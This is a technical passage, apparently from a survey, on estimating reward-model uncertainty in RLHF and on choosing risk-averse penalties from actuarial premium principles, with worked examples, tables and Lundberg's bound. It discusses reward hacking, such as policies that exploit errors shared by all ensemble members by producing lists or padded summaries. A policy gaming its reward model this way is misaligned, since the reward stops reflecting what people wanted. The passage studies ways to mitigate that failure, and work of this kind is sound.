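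To solve this, they collect a second kind of label, which records whether a response clears each of two fixed quality thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and a response clears the first with probability 84% and the second with probability 16%. The mean is then one standard deviation above 0 and one below 2, so r = 1 and s = 1. If the probabilities were 69% and 31%, r would still be 1 but s would be 2. In their experiments, the labels came from other reward models or AI judges, so errors in those models can carry over.

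However, s mostly measures how much people disagree. If a thousand judges split evenly over a response, s is large, but the average judgment is known precisely and more data would not reduce s. The same applies when Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, prompt a language model for a range of scores that should be wider where people are likely to disagree. Penalizing such a measure steers an agent away from controversial answers, which may be worth doing but offers little protection against errors in the reward model.

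*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty with a distribution that narrows as data accumulate. The method estimates the probability that a path, mainly a robot's, beats an average one. A Beta distribution describes the uncertainty about this probability, and its two parameters act as counts of wins and losses. With three wins and one loss, the estimate is 75% with a standard deviation of 19 points. With 300 wins and 100 losses, it is still 75%, but the standard deviation is 2 points. This is the kind of reward uncertainty that a penalty should be based on. The method needs one extra network to predict the counts and another to generate rewards, and the predicted counts may be wrong for paths unlike those in the data.

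### Feature-prediction error

The fourth method measures how unfamiliar a response is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the features that a frozen reward model computes at one of its inner layers. The predictor is trained on ordinary responses sampled from the language model. For a new response, the uncertainty is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. This distance should be small for responses like those in the predictor's training data and larger for others.

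Training the predictor requires prompts but no human judgments. Scoring a response takes two more forward passes, so the added computation is of the same order as the scoring itself. Both passes can run in parallel with the reward model's own.

A more accurate predictor is not necessarily better at detecting unusual responses. The larger predictors that Yu and colleagues tried had about half the error of the small ones on ordinary responses, but were slightly less useful for choosing among 512 answers because they had also become good at reproducing the features of unusual responses. Predicting the reward model's features worked much better than predicting those of a randomly initialized network.

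In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to an arithmetic problem first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. But the answer also lacked the required format, which they think is probably why it looked unfamiliar. An excellent answer in an unusual style could fall just as far. Prediction error is also not in units of reward, so it needs a conversion rate before it can replace the variance in the entropic formula.

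### Removing offsets

Comparisons determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so each member of an ensemble can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. The raw variance of the scores includes the variance of these constants, even though they don't affect which response is better.

Suppose three models score a reference response and two candidates, A and B:

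| | Reference | A | B | A − reference | B − reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Model 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Mean | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

All three models score A exactly 2 points above the reference, but they disagree about whether B is better than the reference. A penalty on the variance of the raw scores would still favour B, because A's raw scores vary more across the models. Subtracting the reference score from each model's scores removes the offsets between models, and the penalty then favours A.

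These numbers are extreme. If the offsets were uncorrelated with the models' real disagreements, they would add the same amount to every response's variance and would not change a ranking by mean minus variance. But in a small ensemble, the two will often be correlated by chance. A rule that takes the lowest score is even more vulnerable, because it may rank responses by the scores of whichever model has the lowest offset.

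In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) show how large offsets can be. They trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data. For reasoning prompts, the median variance of the accepted response's score was 4.44, but the median variance of its lead over the rejected response was only 0.01. For chat prompts, the figures were 3.81 and 1.38. If the models' errors on the two responses were independent, the lead would vary more than a single score, so most of the variance in the scores must be common to both responses.

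A Bayesian last layer has the same problem. A feature that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out of z⁺ − z⁻, so its weight stays as uncertain as it was before training. In the earlier example, if the second feature describes the prompt, the rewards of responses (1, 1) and (0, 1) have variances of 1.01 and 1, but the difference between them has a variance of only 0.01. Using z − z_ref in the formula instead of z fixes this. Zhang and colleagues build their matrix from the embeddings themselves rather than from differences, so a feature that appears often can be assigned low uncertainty even if no comparison ever tested it.

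Developers can also handle offsets during training. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on (r(y⁺) + r(y⁻))², which pulls the two scores in each pair toward opposite sides of zero. Xu and colleagues require all rewards to sum to zero. Subtracting a reference score needs no retraining, but it makes the reference look perfectly certain and adds any error in its score to every candidate's score, so the average score of several ordinary responses is a better reference than the score of one.

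### Errors that all the models share

Subtracting a reference cannot help when all the reward models make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such cases, even when the models in the ensemble were pretrained with different seeds. When they trained an assistant against an ensemble, about half of its answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. In another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so the differences between their scores gave no warning. Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where the models may all extrapolate in the same way.

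Later work made the limit precise. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error on a response into a part c that all the models share and a part u of its own. With J models,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

If five reward models share an error c with Var(c) = 1 and each has an independent error u with Var(u) = 0.1, their disagreement is 0.08, but the error of their average score has variance 1.02. If instead Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1, their disagreement is 0.8 and the error of the average has variance 0.2. A penalty proportional to disagreement would be ten times as large in the second case, even though the average score is more reliable there.

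Analyzing the scores alone cannot detect error that all the models share. If a response were truly one point better and every model's error on it were one point lower, all the scores would be the same. Finding shared errors requires an outside measure of quality, such as fresh human judgments or a program that checks answers.

If the models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, J models are equivalent to only J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four real reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to no more than 1.8. The panel may be equivalent to more than 1.5, because they measured quality with another learned model, whose mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel. Two outside measures with independent errors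 would solve this, but such measures are hard to find. Two held-out models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### Sampling error in small ensembles

An ensemble is a small sample of the reward models that training could have produced. For K members with normally distributed scores, Hahami and colleagues give the relative standard error of the variance of its scores as √(2/(K − 1)). This error is 71% with five members and 47% with ten, and reducing it to 20% takes 51. With five members, the estimated variance has a 95% chance of falling between 12% and 279% of the true value.

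Searching over many responses makes this worse. Suppose 100 responses are equally uncertain and five models with independent errors score them all. The lowest of the 100 estimated variances will typically be about 6% of the true variance. Penalising estimated variance then favours responses whose uncertainty the ensemble has underestimated, much as best-of-N favours responses whose reward the reward model has overestimated.

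The direct estimate of the entropic certainty equivalent averages over the ensemble members' scores instead of the full posterior. This estimate is too optimistic on average because the logarithm in the formula is concave. The formula depends heavily on rare low scores, which a small ensemble usually doesn't contain.

The reward of the earlier response has mean 1 and variance 4. If the posterior is normal and α = 2, the true certainty equivalent is 1 − 4 = −3. The lowest of five scores drawn from this posterior averages −1.33. The direct estimate cannot be lower than the lowest score, so on average it is at least 1.67 points too high. With α = 20, the true value is −39, but the estimate still averages at least −1.33. An agent that uses this estimate is much less risk-averse than it would be if it used the true value.

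More data reduce the bias only slowly when α is large. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, simulated an insurer that sets premiums from past losses with the same formula. The average loss was 2.4, and the correct premium for α = 2 was about 3.27. Even with 500 past losses, the calculated premium tended to be well below the correct one. They correct for this by fitting a distribution to the data, simulating new samples from it to estimate the shortfall, and adding that to the original estimate. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit was not enough, so they designed fits that account for rare large losses.

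Five scores are too few to fit anything so detailed. Hahami and colleagues recommend the mean minus α/2 times the sample variance. This is unbiased when the posterior is normal, but the variance estimate still has the 71% sampling error. A Bayesian last layer avoids this sampling error by calculating the variance directly, although the accuracy of the result depends on the layer's assumptions.

### Checking the estimates

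The easiest check is to group held-out comparisons by predicted probability and measure how often judges agreed with the prediction in each group. If the model predicts 80% in a group and judges agree only 70% of the time, the gap is 10 points. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. *RewardUQ* extends this to upper and lower bounds on the probability, counting a gap only when the true frequency falls outside the bounds.

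Very wide bounds always pass this test, so *RewardUQ* also counts how often a method is confidently right and how often it is confidently wrong. It calls a prediction confident when the reward intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but an ensemble of small heads beat it on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the embedding fixed did much better when the network had already been tuned as a reward model.

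Another check is whether the reward model is more accurate on the half of the responses with the lowest uncertainty than on a random half. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), dropout, ensembles and several other existing methods generally passed, but how well they did varied across three datasets.

Poor calibration can start with the labels. Hahami and colleagues note that ordinary training treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. They suggest training on the judges' degree of confidence.

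Zhang and colleagues tested their uncertainty estimate on the responses that optimization selects, which none of these checks covers. They trained a policy against a reward model while tracking a gold reward, and found that their last-layer uncertainty rose as the two rewards diverged.

A developer without a gold reward can collect responses already known to be hacks, such as padded summaries, and pair each with an ordinary response to the same prompt. If the hack has the higher uncertainty in only about half of the pairs, the measure cannot detect that kind of hack, and no value of α will fix this. The test should also include honest answers of the same length as the hacks, because otherwise a measure that only tracks length would pass.

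## Choosing the form of the penalty

A designer who has an estimate of uncertainty must still decide how much to subtract from a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, gives the general form of the penalized score as r − λs, where r is the estimated reward, s is a measure of its uncertainty and λ is the weight on that measure. The measure s could be the variance of an ensemble's scores, their standard deviation or something else, and the choice can change how responses are ranked.

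A risk-averse agent can score responses the way an insurer prices policies. An insurer that takes on an uncertain loss normally charges the expected loss plus a loading for risk. A risk-averse agent that picks a response with uncertain reward r values it at the expected reward minus a loading. Because a reward is a negative loss, any premium principle π (a rule for setting premiums) gives a scoring rule, −π(−r). Actuaries have compared these principles since the 1970s, and most of their findings carry over.

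Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −3, while all ten score an alternative 0.5. The first response has a mean of 1, a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. An agent that maximizes the mean score would pick the first response.

### Premium principles as scoring rules

Denuit (1999) writes in *The Exponential Premium Calculation Principle Revisited* that most insurers charge the expected loss plus a fixed percentage. He objects that two risks with the same mean then get the same premium, however much their spreads differ. This principle would be useless for an agent, because multiplying every mean reward by the same factor leaves the ranking of its options unchanged.

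The variance principle subtracts a multiple of the variance, giving the score μ − λσ². Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) apply it to ensembles as "uncertainty-weighted optimization" in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. In the example, the disputed response's score falls to 0.5 when λ = 0.125, or α = 0.25 in the notation used so far.

The standard deviation principle gives μ − kσ, which reaches 0.5 when k = 0.25. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) tried both the standard deviation and variance penalties on a reward model with 70 million parameters, picking the best of up to 12,500 responses. The two penalties did about equally well, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance. We would expect this if the responses were about equally uncertain, because σ² is almost linear in σ over a short range, so the two penalties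 give nearly the same ranking.

The exponential principle gives the entropic certainty equivalent. For the disputed response it is

−(1/α) ln(0.8 e^(−2α) + 0.2 e^(3α))

which falls below 0.5 at α ≈ 0.21.

Distortion principles change the probabilities of the rewards but not the rewards themselves. They order the possible rewards from worst to best, shift weight toward the worst and take the mean under the new weights. In the example, the agent switches to the sure response once the distortion raises the two dissenting models' combined weight from 20% to more than 30%. At 30%, the mean is 0.3 × (−3) + 0.7 × 2 = 0.5, which equals the sure response's reward.

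The best-known distortion rule is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases. For the disputed response, it is 0 over the worst half and −3 over the worst fifth. Brown and colleagues balance the mean return against CVaR across possible reward functions, and *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends their method to problems with continuous states and actions. CVaR is stricter than a quantile, which can ignore how bad the worst scores are. The 25% quantile of the ten scores is 2, and would still be 2 if the two dissenting models gave −300. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) note that the Basel Committee, which sets banking standards, replaced a quantile rule with CVaR for market risk in 2014.

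The worst-case principle sets the penalty to the largest possible loss, so the score is the lowest in the ensemble, here −3. Coste and colleagues point out that it has no parameter to tune and prevents overoptimization as long as at least one model does not overestimate the reward, but they warn that it can be too conservative. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) prefers it to the mean and to a lower confidence bound, partly because it is simpler. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies it to policies that are trained directly on comparisons and whose probabilities imply a reward.

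The table compares the rules. The last column shows how each rule treats rare disasters, using a response that has a 0.1% chance of earning a reward of −100 and otherwise earns 2.

| Rule | Does a surely better option always score higher? | Do scores add over independent risks? | Does doubling the reward double the penalty? | Score with a rare disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | There is no penalty | 1.90 (counts by probability alone) |
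| Variance, α = 0.25 | No | Yes | No, it quadruples it | 0.60 (counts by squared distance from the mean) |
| Standard deviation, k = 0.25 | No | No | Yes | 1.09 (the same, but the square root softens it) |
| Entropic, α = 0.25 | Yes | Yes | No, it more than doubles it | −72 (counts exponentially more the worse it is) |
| CVaR, worst 20% | Yes | No | Yes | 1.49 (averaged with milder cases) |
| Worst case | Yes | Yes | Yes | −100 (decides the score alone) |

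Only the entropic and worst-case rules would lead the agent to take a sure 0.5 instead of this response.

### When a better option scores lower

The variance rule can score one option below another even if the first has the higher reward whichever reward model is right. Gerber's *On Additive Premium Calculation Principles* (1974) gives an example from insurance, a loss that is either 0 or 10 with equal probability. The loss has mean 5 and variance 25, so a premium equal to the mean plus 0.3 times the variance is 12.5, which nobody would pay because the loss is at most 10.

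In the ten-model example with α = 4, the variance rule scores the disputed response at 1 − 2 × 4 = −7. The agent would therefore prefer a response that all ten models score at −5, even though every model scores the disputed response higher.

The problem can also arise at ordinary settings. Coste and colleagues found λ = 0.5 the most effective weight in their best-of-N runs, which means α = 1. Suppose nine models score a response 0 and the tenth scores it 3. The mean is 0.3 and the variance 0.81, so the score is about −0.1, less than for a response that all ten score 0. At this weight, if nine models agree and the tenth scores a response more than about 2.2 points higher, the response gets a lower overall score than if the tenth had agreed with them. Some developers may want that, because a single high score can be a sign that the policy has found an error in that model. But if the disagreement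 casts doubt on the other nine scores too, the posterior should include rewards below 0, and including them would lower the score under any of these rules.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a family of risk-averse scores, the optimized certainty equivalents, which never give a lower score to an option that is certain to be better. The family includes the entropic rule and CVaR. It includes the variance rule with α = 1 only when no possible reward exceeds the mean by more than 1. For other values of α, rescaling the rewards gives a limit of 1/α. In the ten-model example, the highest score is 1 point above the mean, so the variance rule is safe there up to α = 1. The lone score of 3 is 2.7 points above its mean, well over the limit for α = 1.

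### Gerber's result on additivity

A rule is additive if its score for the sum of two independent rewards is the sum of its scores for each. An agent using an additive rule can evaluate unrelated tasks one at a time.

Gerber looked for additive rules among premiums that come from a utility function u. Such a premium P for a loss S solves

E[u(P − S)] = 0

so the insurer is indifferent between taking on the risk at that price and doing nothing. He proved that a risk-averse or risk-neutral insurer's premiums are additive only if u is linear or exponential. Linear utility gives the mean, and exponential utility gives the entropic formula.

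One direction is simple. For independent losses, E[exp(α(S₁ + S₂))] is the product of the two separate averages, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. For the other direction, Gerber considered a random number of claims of size z that follows a Poisson distribution with mean m. Many small independent risks add up to such a distribution, so additivity makes the premium proportional to m, and it comes out as −m·u(−z). Putting this into the equation for P and comparing the terms in m² gives

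u(−2z) − 2u(−z)u′(−z) + u″(0)u(−z)² = 0

for every positive z. Only linear and exponential functions satisfy this.

The variance rule is also additive, but Gerber's theorem does not cover it because the rule does not come from a utility function in this way. In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) dropped the assumption of a utility function and required only that the score be additive, never rank a surely better option lower, and give a guaranteed reward of c a score of c. For bounded rewards, every such score is a weighted average of entropic scores with different values of α, counting the mean, the minimum and the maximum as limiting cases.

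They also show what can go wrong without such a rule. Suppose a risk-neutral agent chooses between the disputed response, which has a mean of 1, and a sure 0.9. It picks the disputed response. A second agent uses the entropic rule with α = 0.25 and chooses between an equally disputed response on an unrelated task and a sure 0.5. It values the disputed response at 0.38, so it takes the 0.5. Together they have one disputed response plus 0.5, but the two options they rejected would have given them one disputed response plus 0.9. Mu and colleagues prove that separate choices can never combine this badly if all the agents use the same additive score of this kind, and that no other rules guarantee this. A developer who runs many agents therefore has a reason to give them all the same rule and the same α.

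If the posterior may have heavy tails, where extreme rewards are unlikely but not negligible, the entropic score can be minus infinity. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics*, requires a finite score for every distribution with a finite variance. He keeps additivity and requires that extra spread around the same mean never raise the score. Only the mean minus a multiple of the variance meets these requirements. If the rule must also cover distributions with infinite variance, only the mean does. Mu and colleagues cite an earlier theorem showing that, with heavy tails, the mean is the only additive rule that never ranks a surely better option lower. A developer who wants risk aversion in that setting has to give up either additivity, as CVaR does, or the guarantee for surely better options, as the variance rule does.

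### The dispute over coherent measures

Additivity over independent risks is itself contested. In 1999 Philippe Artzner and three co-authors proposed that a risk measure should be "coherent". For rewards, this means four things:

- A surely better option never scores lower.
- Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the score.
- Doubling every reward doubles the score.
- The score of a total is at least the sum of the scores of its parts.

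Distortion rules, including CVaR, meet all four requirements, while the entropic rule meets only the first two. When two rewards always rise and fall together, the value a distortion rule gives their sum also equals the sum of the values it gives each one.

Tsanakas and Desli (2003), in *Risk Measures and Theories of Choice*, set out the arguments for and against coherent risk measures. Supporters say that doubling a portfolio should double its measured risk, because a change of currency should not matter. They also say that the measured risk of a combined portfolio should never exceed the sum of its parts, because investors would then have an incentive to split their portfolios. Critics reply that doubling a portfolio is not a change of currency, since a loss twice as large can be more than twice as hard to pay. They add that many insurance policies that depend on the same event carry more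 risk together than the sum of their separate risks. Tsanakas and Desli (2005), in *Measurement and Pricing of Risk in Insurance Markets*, add that reinsurers are in practice wary of offering unlimited cover.

They also object to the exponential principle, because its penalty nearly vanishes for small risks. Assuming normal distributions and α = 0.25, a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers a score by only about 0.001, while the standard deviation rule with k = 0.25 lowers it by 0.025. The two penalties are equal at a standard deviation of 2, and above that the exponential penalty is larger.

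They compromise by distorting the probabilities first and then applying the exponential formula. In the ten-model example, raising the dissenters' weight from 20% to 25% lowers the score to 0.75, and an α of 0.1 alone lowers it to 0.78. Doing both lowers it to 0.50. The penalty is then roughly proportional to size for small risks and grows faster for large ones. The combined rule is "convex", meaning that the risk of a mixture of two positions is no greater than the weighted average of their risks. Föllmer and Schied proposed this weaker requirement in 2002, and entropic and distortion rules both satisfy it.

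Majumdar and Pavone argue for distortion rules in robotics. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs, and use it to work out what properties a measure of risk should have. They reject using the worst case as too conservative, since a car whose only goal was never to crash would stay in the garage. They also argue that the deposit should grow in proportion to the costs, but this argument depends on measuring costs in money. Scores learned from comparisons aren't in money, and where they understate how bad disasters are, a penalty that grows faster than the stakes helps.

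A change of units doesn't settle the matter for a reward model, since a developer who doubles all the rewards can halve α. It matters more how errors on different responses are related. Suppose an agent gives two disputed responses like the one in the example:

| Rule | Sum of two separate scores | Score of the total, independent errors | Score of the total, same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
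| Variance, α = 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Entropic, α = 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.70 |
| Standard deviation, k = 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | −6 | −2 | −6 |

Denneberg uses the triangle inequality to prove that the standard deviation of a total is never more than the sum of the separate standard deviations. This is why the third row never falls below 1.

Training normally scores each response separately and averages the results, as in the first column. This gives the right total under the variance and entropic rules if errors are independent across responses, and under the standard deviation rule and CVaR if the errors are the same for every response. Reward hacking is closer to the second case, because the same reward models score every response and a policy that has found an error will exploit it repeatedly. An entropic penalty on single responses therefore understates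 the risk of repeated exploitation. Applying the penalty to the policy's total reward under each reward model would fix this, but that total depends on how many responses it includes, so the right α would too.

### The ensemble rules as one family

Coste and colleagues presented the mean, the variance penalty and the worst case as three separate options. Hahami and colleagues showed in June 2026 that all three come from the entropic formula, which expands into

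CE = μ − (α/2)σ² + (α²/6)κ₃ − (α³/24)κ₄ + …

Here κ₃ is the average of (r − μ)³, which is negative when the low scores lie further from the mean than the high ones, and κ₄ is a similar measure based on fourth powers. As α shrinks to zero, only the first term, the mean, remains. Stopping after the second term gives the variance rule, which is exact for a normal posterior.

As α grows, the entropic score approaches the worst-case score of −3. Two of the ten models give that score, so for large α the entropic score is approximately −3 + (ln 5)/α.

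| α | Entropic score | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.00 |
| 4 | −2.60 | −7.00 |
| Very large | −3 | No lower limit |

Up to α ≈ 1.4 the variance rule is too lenient, because it ignores the long tail of low scores. In the example κ₃ is −12, and including the third term at α = 0.21 lowers the variance rule's 0.58 to 0.49, close to the true value. For the same reason, the variance rule can't distinguish the disputed response from its mirror image, which eight models score 0 and two score 5. Both have a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, so both get 0.5 when α = 0.25. The entropic rule gives the disputed response 0.38 and its mirror image 0.62. Gerber and Denuit both criticize the variance principle for ignoring such asymmetry.

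For larger α the variance rule is too harsh, and above α = 2 its score falls below −3. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the ten models could produce such a score. This is consistent with their advice to use the variance rule with small ensembles, because the correct score depends on whether the ten models are the only possibilities or a sample from a wider posterior. At α = 4, the correct score is −2.6 if they are the only possibilities, but −7 if they are a sample from a normal posterior with mean 1 and variance 4.

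Ten scores can't show which of the two formulas is right. In the normal case, the imagined adversary shifts the mean reward from 1 to −15, which is eight standard deviations, and no ensemble gives evidence about rewards that far out. When the formulas disagree this much, α is too large for what the developer knows about the posterior.

According to Denuit, insurers who know only a few facts about a risk can calculate the premium for the most dangerous risk that fits those facts. For a reward with mean μ, variance σ² and a lowest possible value that is d below the mean, this worst case is a two-point distribution with probability σ²/(σ² + d²) on the lowest value and the rest on μ + σ²/d. With a mean of 1, a variance of 4 and a floor of −3, the formula gives 20% at −3 and 80% at 2, which is the same distribution as the disputed response. The response's entropic score is therefore the lowest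 that any posterior with this mean, variance and floor could have. If the developer thinks the true reward could be as low as −5, the worst-case score at α = 4 is −4.4. This rule needs only a judgment about the floor in addition to the data the variance rule uses, and its score never falls below that floor.

The standard deviation rule and CVaR are not limits of the entropic formula. CVaR corresponds to a different adversary, which can multiply the probability of any case by up to 1/q without penalty, where q is the chosen worst fraction. For the worst fifth, the maximum factor is five, enough to put all the weight on the two dissenting models.

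### Which form suits which case

If the posterior is normal, for example from a Bayesian last layer, the choice is between penalizing the standard deviation and penalizing the variance. Every distortion rule reduces to μ − kσ, with k ≈ 1.4 for the mean of the worst 20% of the posterior, and the entropic rule reduces to the variance rule. Penalizing the variance is better if large uncertainties are disproportionately dangerous or if the agent must add up scores from unrelated tasks. Penalizing the standard deviation is better if the scale of the rewards changes during training, because k then needs no adjustment.

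With an ensemble of five or ten models, the variance rule is a reasonable default while α is small. The developer should check that no score exceeds its ensemble's mean by more than 1/α, and use Denuit's bound for responses that fail the check. With hundreds of posterior samples, or when the models' scores form two clusters, the entropic formula is better because it accounts for the shape of the distribution. It is also the natural choice for an agent that plans over many steps, though it then raises questions about consistency.

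CVaR suits heavy-tailed posteriors, and Hahami and colleagues recommend it for them. But it dilutes rare disasters by averaging them with milder outcomes. In the first table, a 0.1% chance of −100 lowered the score only from 2 to 1.49. If a single such outcome would be unacceptable, the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages must be about as small as the disaster's probability, and estimating CVaR then takes thousands of samples.

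The worst case is hardest to justify as a general rule. Hahami and colleagues consider it appropriate where the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong. But a small ensemble captures only a few of the ways it could be wrong, and the number of models affects how cautious the agent is, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. For a normal posterior, the lowest of five scores averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean and the lowest of ten averages 1.54, so going from five models to ten makes the agent more cautious.

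A developer can detect a bad choice of penalty by logging every model's score for each response, along with the penalized score. If the agent rejects a response that all the models scored higher than the one it picked, the variance or standard deviation penalty is too strong, or the developer should use the entropic rule instead. If removing any one model often changes the agent's choice, the rule relies too much on the lowest score. The developer can also take a few responses on which the models disagree and lower their worst scores by another ten points. If the penalized score hardly changes, the rule, like a quantile, doesn't account for how bad the worst outcomes are. If the agent then refuses almost everything, one unlikely possibility is determining its choices, and the developer should reduce α or check whether that possibility is real.

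## Setting the risk parameter from a tolerated loss

An insurance company can choose α without a theory of how risk-averse it should be. It holds a reserve to pay claims that exceed its premiums, and its managers can say what chance of using up that reserve they accept. The size of the reserve and that chance determine α. An agent's developer can similarly choose α from a tolerated shortfall in reward, but the resulting guarantee covers less.

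### Lundberg's bound

Suppose an insurer starts with a reserve R, collects a premium c every year and pays total claims S. The yearly claims are independent and all have the same distribution. Ruin means that the reserve falls below zero at any time in the future. If the insurer charges the exponential premium, c = (1/α) ln E[exp(αS)], rearranging gives

E[exp(α(S − c))] = 1

Let U be the reserve at some later time. Each year lowers U by S − c, which multiplies exp(−αU) by exp(α(S − c)), a factor that averages 1. The average of exp(−αU) therefore stays at its starting value, exp(−αR). It also stays there if the insurer stops trading at ruin, because the years it skips would not have changed the average. Wherever ruin has happened, U is negative and exp(−αU) is more than 1. Everywhere else it is still positive. The average is therefore at least the probability of ruin, ψ, so

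ψ ≤ exp(−αR)

This is Lundberg's bound. *A Note on Positive Supermartingales in Ruin Theory* (Schmidt, 1989) gives an elementary proof that also covers higher premiums, for which the yearly factor averages less than 1.

The true probability of ruin can be well below the bound. *The Ruin Problem with a Finite Time Horizon* (Amsler, 1984) gives the example of a portfolio with average claims of 100 a year, a premium of 110 and a reserve of 25. There α is about 0.20 and the bound is 0.67%, but the true probability is 0.24%. They differ because the reserve falls past zero when the insurer fails. It starts at 25 and moves in steps of 10, so a failed insurer always ends up at −5, where exp(−αU) is 2.7 instead of 1. In this example, 80% of ruins happen within five years.

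### Bühlmann's rule

Bühlmann (1985), in *Premium Calculation from Top Down*, used the bound in reverse. An insurer that accepts a probability of ruin ψ can set exp(−αR) equal to ψ and solve for α:

α = |ln ψ| / R

The reserve matters more than the probability. Halving R doubles α, but cutting ψ from 1% to 0.1% raises it by only half.

The insurer still has to choose R. A larger reserve allows a smaller α and lower premiums, but the investors who supply it want a yearly return i on their money. Using the variance approximation, the insurer must collect

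E[S] + |ln ψ| σ² / (2R) + iR

where σ² is the variance of total claims. This is lowest at R = σ √(|ln ψ| / (2i)), where the charge for risk and the payment to investors are equal.

Bühlmann's example has 25 independent risks. Five are large, with mean 5 and variance 25, and twenty are small, with mean 1 and variance 1. Together they have mean 45 and variance 145. With ψ = 1%, he gets these results:

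| Portfolio | Required yield | Best reserve | α | Total premium | Premium per large risk | Premium per small risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 risks | 2% | 129.19 | 0.0356 | 50.17 | 5.89 | 1.036 |
| 25 risks | 5% | 81.71 | 0.0564 | 53.17 | 6.41 | 1.056 |
| 25 risks | 10% | 57.77 | 0.0797 | 56.55 | 6.99 | 1.080 |
| 50 risks | 2% | 182.70 | 0.0252 | 97.31 | 5.63 | 1.025 |

Each single premium is the mean plus α times the variance. Half of that loading protects against ruin and the other half pays the investors.

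Bühlmann sets α for the whole portfolio before he prices any single risk, because the company goes bankrupt as a whole. An actuary can't determine α from one fire policy. Bühlmann calls it unreasonable to find the "correct" premium for each risk and hope that the total suffices. Once α is fixed, the actuary can use the variance or exponential principle to divide the total premium among single risks, since both are additive for independent risks. The total premium at the best reserve is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. That formula is unsuitable for single risks, because applying it to each of the 25 separately would bring in a total of 64.3 instead of 50.17.

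In the last row of the table, the portfolio doubles. The standard deviation of total claims grows only by a factor of √2, because independent claims partly cancel, and the best reserve grows with it. So α and the loading on each risk shrink by the same factor. But α shrinks only because the investors put in more money. If the reserve stayed at 129.19, α would stay at 0.0356 and the bound at 1%, and the insurer would need to collect 97.75, hardly more than the optimum.

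Bühlmann assumed a stable business that earns no interest on its reserve. He also tried a more lenient version, in which the insurer earns interest and can go into debt as long as its premiums cover the interest it owes. The total premium had the same form, but at ψ = 1% the loading was only a little over half as large. So even in insurance, the rule determines the loading only to within a factor of about two.

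### The same bound for a reward

For a single choice, the derivation is shorter and needs fewer assumptions. Let CE be the entropic certainty equivalent of an option with uncertain reward r, so that E[exp(−αr)] = exp(−αCE). The reward falls R or more below CE exactly when exp(−αr) is at least exp(−αCE + αR). Markov's inequality says that a positive quantity reaches a level t with probability at most its average divided by t. Therefore

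P(r ≤ CE − R) ≤ exp(−αCE) / exp(−αCE + αR) = exp(−αR)

Suppose a developer will tolerate a shortfall of 20 reward units with a probability of at most 1%. Then α = 4.605/20, or about 0.23. The earlier example response, with mean 1 and variance 4, has a certainty equivalent of 0.54, and its true reward has at most a 1% chance of being below −19.46.

For that response the guarantee is almost uninformative, because −19.46 is more than ten standard deviations below the mean. The rule matters more for options that could go badly wrong. Suppose an option has a 1% chance of a loss D. The average of exp(−αr) over its outcomes is then at least 0.01 × exp(αD), so its certainty equivalent is at most 20 − D, whatever its other outcomes are. This means the loss can never be more than 20 points below the option's certainty equivalent, however large D is.

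The bound is relative to the score, so an agent with only bad options can still suffer a large loss. The bound is more useful if the agent has a safe default, such as declining the task, with a known reward. If the agent leaves the default only for options whose certainty equivalent is higher than that reward, it has at most a 1% chance of ending up more than 20 points below the default's reward.

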